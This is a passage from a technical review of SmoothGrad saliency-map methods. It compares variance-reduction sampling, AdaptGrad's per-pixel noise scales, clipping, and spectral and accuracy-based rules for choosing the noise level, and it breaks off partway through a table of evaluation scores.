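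**Paired noise**, also called antithetic sampling, uses each noise image twice, adding it to the picture once and subtracting it once. Any part of the gradient's variation that changes sign with the noise cancels when the two gradients are averaged. If the gradient changes almost linearly around the picture, pairing removes nearly all the sampling error.

For the two-ripple function at σ = 0.01, the effect of pairing depends strongly on position. At x = 0.005, the fast ripple's contributions cancel exactly, and the error with 25 pairs is about 0.003, compared with 0.31 for 50 independent samples. At x = 0, a peak of the ripple, both copies in a pair have the same gradient, so the second adds no information and the error rises to 0.44. Averaged over all positions in the fast ripple, pairing leaves the mean squared error unchanged.

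For an image network, a pilot run can show whether pairing helps. Pairing reduces the overall error if the errors of the two gradients in a pair tend to point in opposite directions, and increases it if they tend to point in the same direction. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) found that paired samples generally performed poorly compared with other ways of reducing variance, but its experiments didn't cover saliency maps.

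Quasi-random noise spreads the samples more evenly than independent draws do. For well-behaved functions, *Local antithetic sampling with scrambled nets* (2008) gives an error that falls almost as fast as 1/n for quasi-random points and almost as fast as 1/n^1.5 for a randomised version, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling. This advantage can disappear when there are many inputs. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* gives a rate of 1/n^(1 + 2/d) for the variance of randomised quasi-random sampling with d inputs. The rate is 1/n² with two inputs, but with 150,528 inputs the exponent is 1.00001, which is practically the same as the 1/n variance of plain sampling.

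Quasi-random noise could still help in practice despite these rates. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) applied randomised quasi-random noise to diffusion models, which generate images from noise. The confidence intervals were several times narrower than with plain sampling, even though the noise had more dimensions than the method usually suits. SmoothGrad may benefit less because the gradient of a ReLU classifier jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The formula s/√n doesn't apply to quasi-random samples because they aren't independent, but a user can estimate the error by repeating the procedure with several independent randomisations and comparing the resulting maps.

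**Smoothed differentiation** avoids averaging over complete noisy gradients. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as SmoothDiff and reported a more than 100-fold speed-up. "Shattered gradients" are the sharp local fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) also attributes these fluctuations to activation functions such as ReLU.

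SmoothDiff breaks the network's average gradient into the average derivatives of its parts and estimates averages only for the non-linear parts. A linear layer has the same derivative for every noisy copy of the input, so it needs no averaging. A ReLU's derivative is 0 or 1, so its average is the share of noisy copies for which the ReLU is active.

Combining separate averages can introduce an error. Suppose two ReLUs in successive layers are each active for half of the noisy copies. If they are active for the same copies, the average of their combined derivative is 0.5, but multiplying their separate averages gives 0.25. This error is a bias, so extra samples don't remove it. To check whether SmoothDiff, the faster method, is noticeably less accurate for a particular network, one can compare its maps for a few pictures with SmoothGrad maps made from several thousand samples.

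Semantic Pullbacks, the method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), also avoids repeated noisy passes. It replaces the network's hard on-off switches with soft ones that can be computed directly from a formula. The result is a different kind of map, not a faster estimate of the smoothed gradient.

Blurring a finished map is another option that takes little compute, because it needs no noisy copies. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* found that a Gaussian blur could greatly improve how well two related gradient-based methods located objects, particularly in networks without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a network). But the blur also spread some saliency into neighbouring areas that should have had none. Blurring can hide sampling error, but unlike adding samples, it lowers the map's resolution.

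## Giving each pixel its own noise scale

SmoothGrad applies the same noise scale σ to every pixel. White is the highest value a pixel can have, so noise that brightens a white pixel produces a value that no real picture contains. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues blamed such values for the grain left in their map of a dog and proposed AdaptGrad, which lowers σ for pixels near either end of the range of pixel values (revised version: Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

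### Pixel values that no photo contains

In the 2024 version, Zhou and colleagues added 20 percent noise to 1,000 ImageNet photos. This pushed 12.62 percent of the pixel values outside the valid range, and every photo had some values out of range. It was almost inevitable that every photo would be affected, because even a uniformly mid-grey picture, where every pixel is as far as possible from both ends of the range, would have about 1,870 of its 150,528 values pushed out of range in each noisy copy.

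The chance that noise pushes a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 depends strongly on the pixel's brightness, as the table shows.

| Pixel value | At 10 percent noise | At 20 percent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | 16 percent | 31 percent |
| 0.25 | 0.6 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 1.2 percent |

For a pixel at distance a from one end of the range, the chance of crossing that end is Φ(−a/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, averaging over all distances and counting both ends gives:

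**expected share out of range = 2 ∫ Φ(−a/σ) da ≈ 2σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.8σ**

That is 8 percent of values at 10 percent noise and 16 percent at 20 percent noise. The measured 12.62 percent is lower than the 16 percent, probably because photos have more mid-tones than an even spread. Weaker noise therefore produces fewer invalid values, except at pixels that are exactly black or white. Half of the noisy values at those pixels are invalid at any σ, although with weaker noise they fall less far outside the valid range.

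Out-of-range values matter if the network behaves differently there. Suppose a score rises with a slope of 1 for every valid value of a pixel, but with a slope of 5 above 1, where the network had no training data. For a pixel at 0.9 and a σ of 0.2, the noisy value exceeds 1 in about 31 percent of the copies, so the smoothed gradient is about 2.2 instead of 1. This error is a bias, so taking more samples brings the estimate closer to 2.2, not to 1.

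It is less clear whether real networks behave like this. Nothing in a ReLU network marks the end of the valid range, and its first layer adds up many pixel values. A value of 1.1 next to one of 0.8 may give the same sum as two valid values. Noisy copies also differ from the training photos even when every pixel is valid, since ordinary photos don't have strong independent noise in every pixel.

Paper Notes' *AdaptGrad*, a machine-written summary of the revised version, reports that maps were less sparse when more values were out of range and when those values were further out. A map is sparse when a few pixels hold most of its total saliency, and Zhou and colleagues use sparseness to measure noise. The correlation fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because raising σ both pushes more values out of range and tends to increase the sampling error. Pictures with large black or white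 areas also differ from others in contrast and often in subject.

### How AdaptGrad sets the noise

AdaptGrad changes only the step that draws the noise:

1. For each colour value xᵢ, find rᵢ, its distance to the nearer end of the valid range.
2. Choose a confidence level c. Zhou and colleagues recommend 0.95.
3. Compute the noise scale for that value as **σᵢ = rᵢ / (√2 × erfinv((1 + c)/2))**.
4. Draw each value's noise with its own σᵢ, then average the gradients as in SmoothGrad.

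The inverse error function, erfinv, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With c = 0.95 the denominator is 2.24, so σᵢ = rᵢ/2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 gets 22 percent noise, one at 0.25 gets 11 percent and one at 0.1 gets 4.5 percent. Pure black and pure white pixels get none. The method needs no extra passes through the network.

The formula is meant to keep a pixel's chance of leaving the range below 1 − c, or 5 percent, but it is stricter than necessary. It puts the nearer end of the range 2.24 standard deviations away, which leaves a 1.25 percent chance of crossing it. The total chance is highest for a mid-grey pixel, which can leave on either side, and even then it is 2.5 percent. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way and would allow a mid-grey pixel 26 percent noise.

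Users still have to choose c, much as they choose the noise level in SmoothGrad. The formula also uses only the distance to the nearer end of the pixel's valid range. A pixel at 0.1 gets very little noise because it can fall by only 0.1, even though it could rise by 0.9. Using that extra room would require asymmetric noise, which would probably brighten the pixel on average, so the map would describe the network's behavior around a different image.

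The choice of range matters even more here than in SmoothGrad. The earlier foggy photo has values between 0.4 and 0.6. If the range is the full 0 to 1, every pixel is far from both ends and gets 18 to 22 percent noise, about as large as the photo's whole contrast. No pixel gets more than 4.5 percent if the photo's own range is used instead.

Normalised photos need separate limits for each colour channel. With PyTorch's usual values, white is 2.25 in the red channel and 2.64 in the blue. If the software uses 2.64 as the upper limit for all three, a fully bright red value appears to be below its maximum. It then gets noise of about 4 percent of the red channel's range, and half of its noisy values are invalid.

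### What the sparseness scores measure

The main numerical test measured the sparseness of maps from VGG16, and Zhou and colleagues count a higher score as better. The table gives the sparseness scores from both versions of the paper and the results of two further checks on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, for which lower scores are better. The figures for the revised version and the MNIST checks come from Paper Notes.

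| Method | Sparseness, 2024 version | Sparseness, revised version | Consistency, MNIST | Invariance, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.02076 | 0.3483 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.529 | 0.01911 | 0.3613 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.561 | 0.574 | 0.02024 | 0.3484 |

AdaptGrad gave the sparsest maps in both versions, and Paper Notes reports consistent results for ResNet-50 and Inception v3. SmoothGrad's maps were less sparse than the vanilla gradient's. Since SmoothGrad is best at reducing visible noise, this suggests that sparseness does not measure noise.

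One reason is that sparseness doesn't depend on where the salient pixels are. The usual measure is the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same saliency and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it. Shuffling the pixels of a map at random destroys the outline of the dog but leaves the index unchanged. Sampling error also affects the index, because it brightens the background. A map of only normally distributed error, with the same variance at every pixel, has a Gini index of 0.41.

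A sparser map can also be much less faithful. In an example in *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), sparsifying a finished gradient map raised its Gini index from 42 to 72 percent. But on a faithfulness test that removes the most salient pixels first, the sparsified map scored 17 percent of what the original did. In their work on adversarial training, Bhusal and colleagues therefore measured sparseness, two kinds of stability and faithfulness separately. AdaptGrad's maps need a similar test of faithfulness in addition to their sparseness scores.

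The invariance check measures whether a map stays stable when a constant is added to the input. AdaptGrad's score is almost identical to the vanilla gradient's, and Paper Notes counts this as a success. But MNIST digits consist mostly of pure black pixels, with some pure white ones in the strokes, and AdaptGrad adds no noise to either. On such images it nearly reduces to the vanilla gradient, so the two should score alike on almost any test. SmoothGrad did slightly better on the consistency check, where AdaptGrad was again closer to the vanilla gradient. Neither check shows much about photos, where most pixels lie between the extremes.

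The MNIST case also conflicts with earlier evidence on noise levels. Milli and colleagues took the 2017 figure for handwritten digits as evidence for using about 70 percent noise, far more than for photos, but AdaptGrad adds far less than that to the digits.

### The effect of less noise overall

AdaptGrad usually adds less noise than SmoothGrad at 20 percent. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average distance to the nearer end of the range is 0.25, so the average noise level is 0.25/2.24, or about 11 percent. The root-mean-square level, which determines how far the noisy picture is from the original, is about 13 percent. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that distance is about 50 with AdaptGrad and 78 with SmoothGrad.

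The comparison therefore changes both how the noise is distributed among the pixels and its total strength. Weaker noise alone could explain part of the gain, because it usually reduces the sampling error, which lowers the false background and raises the sparseness. Bansal and colleagues showed an example in which a regular ResNet-50's map became noisier as σ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, so lowering the noise from 20 percent to 13 might have cleaned up that map without any per-pixel rule.

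Less noise could also explain why AdaptGrad seems to need fewer samples. Paper Notes reports that AdaptGrad's maps look noticeably cleaner with only 10 samples, while SmoothGrad takes 50 to 70 to settle. SmoothGrad should also settle sooner at 13 percent noise than at 20 percent.

The tests of different values of c support the same conclusion. Raising c from 0.95 to 0.999 reduces the chance that a noisy value passes the nearer end of the range from 1.25 percent to 0.025 percent, and lowers the average noise level from 11 percent to 7 percent. According to Paper Notes, the maps got slightly worse, because the noise became too weak. They should have improved if out-of-range values caused most of the remaining grain. Few values were out of range by then, so c mostly controlled the strength of the smoothing.

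Comparing the methods at matched noise would separate the two effects. For each photo, this would mean computing AdaptGrad's σᵢ values, taking their root mean square and running SmoothGrad with that single σ, using enough samples for both maps to be similarly precise. If pixel values are evenly spread, SmoothGrad at 13 percent noise would still push about 10 percent of them out of range, compared with fewer than 1.5 percent for AdaptGrad. If out-of-range values matter, AdaptGrad should still produce better maps.

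Another control would shuffle AdaptGrad's σᵢ values among the pixels of the photo. The total noise would stay the same, but its strength at each pixel would no longer depend on that pixel's brightness. If the shuffled version did as well as the original, AdaptGrad's performance would not depend on matching each pixel's noise to its distance from the end of the range.

### Unequal smoothing within one map

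A separate σ for each pixel makes the pixels harder to compare. Suppose the score has the same ripple for two pixels, with two cycles between 0 and 1, and both pixels sit where the ripple is steepest, so each has a vanilla gradient of 12.6. One pixel is mid-grey, and AdaptGrad gives it a σ of 0.22, which cuts its gradient to 0.25. The other is nearly black, at 0.05, so its σ is only 0.02 and its gradient only falls to 12.1. The dark pixel then looks almost 50 times as important, only because of its brightness. SmoothGrad would shrink both gradients by the same factor.

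Real networks respond to many pixels together, so the effect will usually be smaller. Still, uneven shrinkage can make a map sparser without making it more faithful. One check is to measure the correlation between a pixel's saliency and its distance from the end of the range in AdaptGrad and SmoothGrad maps of the same photos. A much stronger correlation for AdaptGrad would suggest that the noise rule itself shapes the map.

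Pixels at the ends of the range can still be smoothed, although Paper Notes describes them as receiving no smoothing at all. A black pixel's own value stays fixed, but its derivative also depends on other pixels, so noise on those pixels still changes it. If the score is x₁²x₂, for example, the derivative for x₂ is x₁², which changes with noise on x₁ alone. A single black pixel in a grey area may therefore be smoothed almost as much as its neighbours. In the large black border of an X-ray, however, the neighbours get no noise either, so much of the speckle may remain.

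AdaptGrad also loses part of SmoothGrad's mathematical justification. Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a single smoothed model, so it inherits whatever axioms hold for that model's gradient. AdaptGrad's map for any one picture is still the gradient of a smoothed classifier, with the noise scales fixed at that picture's values, but no single smoothed classifier applies to the whole dataset.

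One could define a single model whose score is the average over AdaptGrad's noise at each picture, but its gradient would differ from AdaptGrad's result. Changing a pixel's brightness also changes its σᵢ, and AdaptGrad leaves out the effect of that change on the averaged score. For f(x) = x² at x = 0.25, AdaptGrad gives 0.50, while the averaged score has a slope of 0.60.

### Clipping the noisy values

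A simpler way to avoid invalid values is to correct them after adding the noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad for pixels from 0 to 1 and keeps every noisy copy within that range. Clipping does this with one extra line of code, which replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Clipping slightly shifts the average of the noisy copies. At 20 percent noise, half the noisy values of a white pixel stay at 1 and the rest are lower, so the pixel's average drops to 0.92. The average for a black pixel rises to 0.08. The noisy copies therefore have less contrast on average than the original, whereas AdaptGrad's noise leaves the average unchanged. But clipping keeps some noise on every pixel, and a white pixel's values still have a standard deviation of about 12 percent of the range. Redrawing out-of-range values until they fit would shift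 the average twice as far, with white at 0.84.

The smoothed gradient also depends on where the software clips the noisy input. If it clips before the gradient calculation, each sample gives the network's ordinary derivative at the clipped picture. If clipping is part of the model that the software differentiates, the derivative is zero for every clipped value, because small changes to the noisy input no longer reach the network. For f(x) = x at x = 1, the first method gives a smoothed gradient of 1 and the second gives 0.5. The second is the exact gradient of a blurred model that clips its input before classifying it, but it can make black and white pixels look about half as important as similar grey ones.

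Paper Notes reports that clipping did worse than AdaptGrad and attributes this to the distorted shape of the noise distribution. The difference in total noise strength may also be part of the reason. For evenly spread pixel values, clipping reduces the root-mean-square noise only from 20 percent to about 18 percent, well above AdaptGrad's 13 percent. Starting with about 14 percent noise before clipping would make the comparison fairer.

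### Other ways to keep or adapt the noise

Bounded noise avoids both the clipping and the remaining out-of-range values. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou and colleagues replace the Gaussian with several alternatives, including a rectangular weighting function, which corresponds to uniform noise between −h and h. They use one width for the whole picture, but h could equal each pixel's distance rᵢ to the nearer end of the range. No value would then leave the range, and a mid-grey pixel would get noise of 29 percent, more than under AdaptGrad.

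Uniform noise multiplies a ripple of frequency k by sin(2πkh)/(2πkh), which shrinks more slowly than the Gaussian factor as k grows and can be negative. A ripple with a wavelength of 4h/3, for example, is inverted and shrunk to 21 percent of its original height, so some pixels could appear with the wrong sign.

NoiseGrad, which the same paper analyses, leaves the picture unchanged and multiplies the network's weights by random factors around 1. This avoids unfamiliar pictures, but the gradients come from altered networks that nobody trained. The user still has to choose the strength of the noise.

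AdaptGrad appears to be the only method from 2025 or 2026 that gives each pixel of a saliency map its own noise scale. SmoothDiff, from Hill and colleagues, instead changes how the average is computed, and could presumably use AdaptGrad's σᵢ values as well. Bhusal and colleagues smooth inside the network, using a Gaussian filter to blur the feature maps during adversarial training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* keeps a single noise level for the whole image.

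The theory of input-dependent noise is more developed in randomised smoothing, a related method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture to guarantee that small changes can't alter the prediction. In 2024 Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues introduced a version that adapts a mask to each picture. Because the mask depends on the input, they had to extend the theory to cover several noisy steps in sequence for the guarantee to hold. AdaptGrad has no comparable theory for noise scales that change with the picture.

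## Choosing the scale by a measured criterion, or averaging over many scales

AdaptGrad sets the noise for each pixel, but the user still chooses its overall strength. In their 2024 work on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed a way to measure which noise scale σ suits a given network and image. They also proposed averaging maps over many scales, which avoids choosing one. Another approach is to raise the noise until the classifier's accuracy drops by a set amount.

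### The spectral selection rule

The rule is for SmoothGrad-Squared. In the band-pass account, each σ makes the map sensitive to one band of frequencies, and the rule selects the σ whose band best matches the frequencies in the model's score. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two curves but not their heights.

On this account, the size of a SmoothGrad-Squared map measures the overlap between the model's spectrum and the filter. Dividing the overlap by the length of each curve (its norm) gives the cosine similarity. The model's spectrum has the same length for every σ, so it can't affect the choice. The filter's length is proportional to 1/σ^(5/2) by Mehrpanah and colleagues' calculation, so dividing by it means multiplying by σ^(5/2):

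**similarity ∝ σ^(5/2) × total size of the SmoothGrad-Squared map**

1. Pick a series of noise scales.
2. Make a SmoothGrad-Squared map of the picture at each scale.
3. Add up all the values in each map to get its total size.
4. Multiply each total by its σ^(5/2).
5. Use the σ with the largest product.

Mehrpanah and colleagues call this σ optimal because, by their measure, it gives the most information about the model, whether or not a person would consider that information relevant. They assume that the similarity has a single peak.

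The table applies the rule to invented totals for one photo. The last column uses an exponent of 3/2 for comparison.

| σ | Total size of the map | Total × σ^(5/2) | Total × σ^(3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.79 | 8.94 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 4.05 | 10.12 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 4.46 | 7.44 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.86 | 3.58 |

The published exponent gives 0.6, and the smaller one, which appears to be correct, gives 0.4. The noise part of the filter has the same total weight at every σ, because the probabilities of the noise add up to 1. This part gets narrower as σ grows, so its height must increase in proportion to σ. The paper's calculation of the filter's length omits that factor, but a measured map includes it. With the factor in both places, the length is proportional to 1/σ^(3/2). The published rule therefore selects stronger noise than its theory supports.

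The σ in this rule is also not the usual noise level. SmoothGrad adds noise to an intact picture, whereas the rule mixes the two:

**noisy copy = (1 − σ) × picture + σ × noise**

Each noisy copy is a mix of the original picture and noise, from the picture alone at σ = 0 to pure noise at σ = 1. Adding noise makes the input values larger, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the model's spectrum depends on the size of its inputs. Mixing is meant to keep the spectrum constant, as the rule requires.

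They also found that the network responds mainly to the ratio of picture to noise, regardless of how the two are combined. A mixture has the same ratio as the intact picture plus σ/(1 − σ) times the noise image. That factor is 0.11 at σ = 0.1, 1 at σ = 0.5 and 9 at σ = 0.9. To convert the factor into a percentage, a user also needs the strength of the noise image, which Mehrpanah and colleagues set with the entropy limit described earlier.

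Mehrpanah and colleagues plotted the average similarity against σ for a ResNet-50, with one curve for 10,000 photos from ImageNet's validation set and another for Food101. The peak of each curve gives one σ for the whole dataset. The rule can also choose σ for each photo. For one example photo, the peak was at 0.5, where the picture and the noise have equal weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that the preferred frequencies may reflect how the people who labelled the photos looked at them, but did not test this.

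A peak in the curve may have little to do with matching frequencies. For the product to fall when σ doubles, the total size of the map must drop below 18 percent of its previous value. The formula behind the rule predicts a drop because it assumes that noise suppresses fast ripples, but noise doesn't suppress them once the gradients are squared. For a single ripple, the squared gradient averaged over all positions is the same at every σ, so the product keeps rising. A peak in a real network more likely occurs because the network's gradients shrink as noise replaces the photo.

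The mixing can even create a peak by itself. If the software differentiates with respect to the original picture instead of the mixed one, the chain rule multiplies every squared gradient by (1 − σ)². The product would then peak at σ = 0.56 even if the network's own gradients didn't change at all. Implementations should therefore differentiate with respect to the mixed picture.

### SpectralLens and ArgLens

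SpectralLens averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over values of σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The software can draw a new σ for every noisy copy, so a single run covers the whole range. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the distribution of σ an explanation prior. An ordinary SmoothGrad-Squared map is the special case in which σ has only one possible value.

Even under a uniform prior, maps with larger totals have more influence on the average. With the invented totals above, the map at σ = 0.2 contributes 20 times as much as the map at 0.8, so the average would mostly resemble the low-noise maps. Dividing each map by its total before averaging would equalize their contributions, but it requires a separate map for each scale.

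The uniform prior also covers the frequencies unevenly. In the band-pass account, a map favours a frequency proportional to 1/σ. Half of the draws of σ fall between 0.5 and 1, where this frequency changes only by a factor of two, while only 9 percent fall between 0.01 and 0.1, where it changes by a factor of ten. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose this prior for simplicity and note that there are many alternatives. SpectralLens therefore gives consistent maps only among users who agree on the prior.

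ArgLens uses the same range of scales but records, for each pixel, the σ at which its SmoothGrad-Squared value is highest. Mehrpanah and colleagues display this as a frequency, 1/(1 + σ), and recommend reading it alongside the SpectralLens map. SpectralLens is meant to show how much the model relies on a pixel, and ArgLens how robust that reliance is to noise. In one of their examples, an animal's nose has a lower frequency than the rest of its head, which they interpret as the nose being a more stable feature for the model.

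They warn against comparing these frequencies between pictures, since a clear sky and the background behind a car can both look low-frequency for different reasons. Comparisons within a picture can also fail. One example is the score sin(4πx) with noise added to x. At x = 0, where the score is steepest, the average squared gradient is 158 without noise and falls towards 79 as the noise grows, so ArgLens returns 0. At x = 0.125, on the crest, it starts at 0 and rises towards 79, so ArgLens returns a large σ. The frequency is the same at both positions. A high ArgLens value may therefore only mean that the score is flat at the original picture.

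Searching for the best scale or averaging over many scales takes more computation than a standard map. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept sampling until their estimates changed by less than 0.005, which took 256 samples per image on average, about five times the usual 50. Searching ten scales would take 500 gradient evaluations with 50 samples each, or 2,560 with 256 samples each.

The selection rule may need less computation for its search, because it uses only the total size of each map, and much of the sampling error averages out over 150,528 values. ArgLens can't save computation this way because it compares the scales separately at every pixel, where sampling error can easily determine which one comes out highest.

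### Scores on ImageNet and Food101

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared their methods with SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared at 10 percent noise, using insertion and deletion scores. They added or removed single pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photos. The table gives the deletion scores, for which lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10 percent noise | 0.179 | 0.213 |
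| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10 percent noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen per image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

For ResNet-50, choosing σ per image gave the worst score of the four, and the fixed 10 percent noise level with squared gradients gave the best. For the vision transformer, both new methods clearly beat the fixed noise level.

On insertion, where higher is better, the per-image choice scored 0.491 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.212 for plain SmoothGrad, but the two maps differ in squaring as well as in σ. The transformer's scores separate the two effects. Squaring the gradients at 10 percent noise raised the insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375, and choosing σ per image raised it further to 0.412. Squaring therefore accounts for about four fifths of the gain in insertion, while the choice of σ accounts for nearly all of the gain in deletion.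 Some of the increase from 0.375 to 0.412 may come from mixing the noise in instead of adding it, because the 10 percent maps used added noise.

Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the per-image choice improved on SmoothGrad-Squared at 10 percent noise on Food101, and they attribute the improvement to the method adapting to the dataset. They conclude that the rule makes the maps consistent without compromising their performance. This is contradicted by the deletion score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which worsened, rising from 0.157 to 0.187.

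Plain SmoothGrad was also at a disadvantage in these tests. Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked its pixels by the negative of the smoothed gradient, which put large positive and large negative derivatives at opposite ends of the ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared puts both near the top.

They based this on a minus sign in their Fourier formula, but another minus sign, in the transform of the score itself, cancels it. For example, the smoothed gradient of f(x) = x is 1 at every σ, so no reversal is needed. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of the averaged gradient, which most SmoothGrad maps of photos display, would have made a fairer comparison.

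A further test on ResNet-50 added and removed small square patches around the chosen pixels. When the patches grew from single pixels to 7 by 7, plain SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.212 to 0.408, while that of the per-image choice fell from 0.491 to 0.472, which cut the per-image choice's lead from 0.279 to 0.064. Plain SmoothGrad had the better deletion score at every patch size. The lead with single pixels was probably large because plain SmoothGrad's map is scattered, and isolated pixels on a blank image give the network little to recognise.

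### Raising the noise until accuracy drops

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier's accuracy, which can be measured without gradients, to choose σ for the weight noise described earlier. The method multiplies each weight by a random factor drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, then averages the gradient maps of many altered networks.

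The criterion comes from Bykov and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad noise of 10 to 20 percent significantly lowers a classifier's accuracy. Some noisy copies of the picture must therefore cross the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients near this boundary, where the model's output changes fastest. If so, weight noise should be strong enough to bring the boundary close to the picture, and a small loss of accuracy would be a sign that it is.

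They measure the loss relative to chance:

**relative accuracy drop = 1 − (accuracy with noise − chance) / (accuracy without noise − chance)**

The scaled drop in accuracy is 0 without noise and 1 when the network is only guessing. Bykov and colleagues recommend the noise scale at which it reaches about 0.05. One of their networks, a small ResNet-9, classified 98.5 percent of its test pictures correctly without noise. The task had ten classes, so guessing would get 10 percent right. The recommended noise scale would therefore lower the network's accuracy to about 10 + 0.95 × 88.5, or 94.1 percent.

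The 5 percent figure comes from experiments on handwritten digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photos. The backgrounds had no relation to the digits, so a faithful map should highlight the digit. For several architectures, more weight noise generally moved the highlights towards the digit until accuracy had dropped by about 5 percent, and away from it after that.

For SmoothGrad alone, Bykov and colleagues recommend the usual percentages rather than the rule. They chose 20 percent, which gave the best maps in most of their experiments. In the appendix, they apply the rule to FusionGrad, their combined method, by fixing the input noise at 10 percent and raising the weight noise until the two together lower accuracy by 5 percent. In the main text, they instead halve the noise that each method would use alone.

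The rule would be easy to adapt to SmoothGrad. A user could add noise to a labelled test set at several values of σ, measure the accuracy at each, and choose the σ where the relative drop reaches 5 percent. This takes only forward passes, and the same σ can be used for every later map from that network.

The 5 percent threshold might not suit SmoothGrad, however. If 20 percent noise gives the best SmoothGrad maps and also lowers accuracy significantly, a 5 percent limit would probably select weaker noise than Bykov and colleagues preferred. Networks can also reach the same percentage loss for different reasons. A network trained on noisy pictures tolerates more noise, so the rule would give it a larger σ even if its gradients were already smooth. A network that separates similar dog breeds may lose accuracy with little noise and get a smaller σ, even if its gradients are erratic.

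The average over a test set also hides differences between pictures. A 5 percent drop in accuracy could mean that every picture is misclassified in a few of its noisy copies, or that a few pictures are misclassified in nearly all of theirs.

The results for NoiseGrad are mixed. On the digits, 83.5 percent of NoiseGrad's most salient pixels fell inside the box around the digit, compared with 82.6 percent for SmoothGrad and 73.2 percent for the vanilla gradient. Bykov and colleagues had chosen the 5 percent threshold on the same dataset, which favours their method.

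On ImageNet photos, the corresponding scores were 68.5 percent for NoiseGrad, 68.8 percent for SmoothGrad and 74.7 percent for FusionGrad. The paper gives SmoothGrad's σ in that test as 0.4758, which is 10 percent of the full range of normalised pixel values, although it describes the setting as 20 percent. FusionGrad used half of that σ (5 percent noise) and half of NoiseGrad's weight noise.

Bykov and colleagues also tuned the noise scale directly for the best localisation score on 200 of the digit pictures. After this tuning, input noise and weight noise scored about equally well. For these pictures, choosing a suitable noise scale mattered more than choosing where to add the noise.

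Weight noise takes longer to compute because a network has many more weights than a picture has pixels. With 100 samples on a GPU, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for a ResNet-18. Bykov and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 samples for NoiseGrad. For FusionGrad they recommend ten altered networks and ten noisy pictures, or 100 gradient evaluations if every network is paired with every picture.

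### What the user still has to choose

All three approaches reduce the temptation to adjust σ until the map shows what the user expects, but they require the user to make other choices. The spectral rule needs an exponent, a way to mix in the noise and a maximum noise strength. SpectralLens needs a distribution over σ, and the accuracy rule needs a threshold. Users could also adjust these by eye, so the approaches prevent such tuning only if these choices are fixed before anyone looks at the maps.

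The spectral rule has the weakest justification of the three, because its formula doesn't describe how noise affects squared gradients and its exponent appears to be wrong. It could still work as a rule of thumb, and sometimes seems to, judging by the transformer's scores. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that it can identify the best-scoring fixed σ for ResNet-50. But a user who trusts insertion and deletion scores enough to accept this evidence could use those scores to choose σ directly.

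The accuracy rule is simpler to interpret because it limits how much the noise may disrupt the classifier. It also gives one σ per network, so all the maps from that network describe the same blurred classifier. Choosing σ per image loses this advantage, as does scaling the noise to each photo's pixel range. But a single σ can't adapt to a photo whose prediction is unusually sensitive to noise.

Measured criteria can also contradict each other. The explanation gap, which Mehrpanah and colleagues introduced in their later work on softened ReLUs, is zero for the vanilla gradient, so minimising it would mean using no noise. The spectral rule, however, can never give σ = 0, because it multiplies the size of the map by a power of σ.

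The digits on random backgrounds would be a good way to compare the criteria, because the background carries no information about the class. One could use each criterion to choose σ for the same networks, make all the maps with SmoothGrad-Squared and enough samples, and measure how much saliency falls on the background. Including fixed noise scales of 10 and 20 percent would show whether any criterion is worth its extra computation.

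## How the settings change the results of evaluations

Choosing the noise scale σ by insertion and deletion scores makes sense only if the scores are dependable. These scores vary with σ and the sample count n, and a benchmark that compares SmoothGrad with other methods uses only one value of each, so a user with other settings may get a different result.

### Scores for single maps

Bansal and colleagues measured how much a map's scores change when one setting changes. They tested SmoothGrad and three methods that hide or blur parts of the image: LIME, a grey patch that slides across the image, and Meaningful Perturbation, which learns the smallest blur that removes the class. For SmoothGrad they varied n from 50 to 800 and kept σ at 0.15, so they did not test the effect of σ.

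Besides insertion and deletion, they used a localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object. For each of the 1,735 photos, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its scores across the settings, then averaged each over all photos. With the four methods pooled, the standard deviation of the localisation error was 51 percent of the mean for regular models and 31 percent for robust ones. For SmoothGrad alone, the figures work out at about 47 and 22 percent.

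The table gives SmoothGrad's mean scores, with the standard deviation in brackets as a percentage of the mean.

| Network | Localisation error | Insertion | Deletion |
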